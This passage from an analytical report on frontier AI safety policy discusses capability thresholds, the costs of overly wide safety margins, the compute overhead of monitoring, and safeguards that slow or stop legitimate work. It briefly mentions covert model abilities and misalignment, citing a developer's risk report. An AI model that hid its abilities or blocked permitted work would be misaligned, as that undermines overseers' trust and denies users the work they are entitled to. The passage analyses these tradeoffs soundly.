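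The Astra decision also bears out a prediction in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers would rely on inability arguments at first and need other arguments once models crossed dangerous thresholds. OpenAI could no longer argue that its best model lacked the ability, so it had to argue that its safeguards would hold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses both kinds of argument. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and, separately, that misalignment is unlikely and safeguards would limit the harm. It lists as one of its limitations that covert abilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

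### The cost of a margin that is too wide

With a margin of 22 points and a threshold of 60%, the developer in the example would take precautions with every model that scored above 38%. A model that scored 45% would need to gain 15 points to become dangerous, and only one of the ten earlier models gained that much. The chance that this model would do so is between 9% and 18%, so the precautions would be unnecessary more than 80% of the time. At 9%, fully effective precautions would be worth taking only if the harm they prevented were at least 11 times the loss they caused. This requirement is easy to meet if the harm is a catastrophe and the precaution is a month's delay, but harder to meet if the precaution keeps a useful model off the market.

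Safety measures have drawbacks, some of them measurable. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to security. Restrictions on hacking ability also affect defenders who want to find and fix flaws before attackers do. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work.

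Caution can also take resources away from better testing. Anthropic found that its original three-month testing schedule led teams to run frequent evaluations instead of thorough ones, so it extended the interval to six months. It also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. That argument suits a company that wants to keep building models, but the problem is real when rivals are close behind.

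People may also stop taking a margin seriously if almost every model exceeds it. Barnett and Thiergart want thresholds much more conservative than reliable tests would require, and they want developers to stop when a model crosses one. They also expect that there will be economic and political pressure to dismiss the result or accept a quick fix, and that pressure will grow if earlier alarms proved false.

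Developers can reduce these drawbacks by matching the precaution to the strength of the evidence. In the example, a score of 45% might justify closer monitoring and another round of elicitation, while a score of 58% might justify delaying release. Anthropic suggests in its policy that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible for automated research, and Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.
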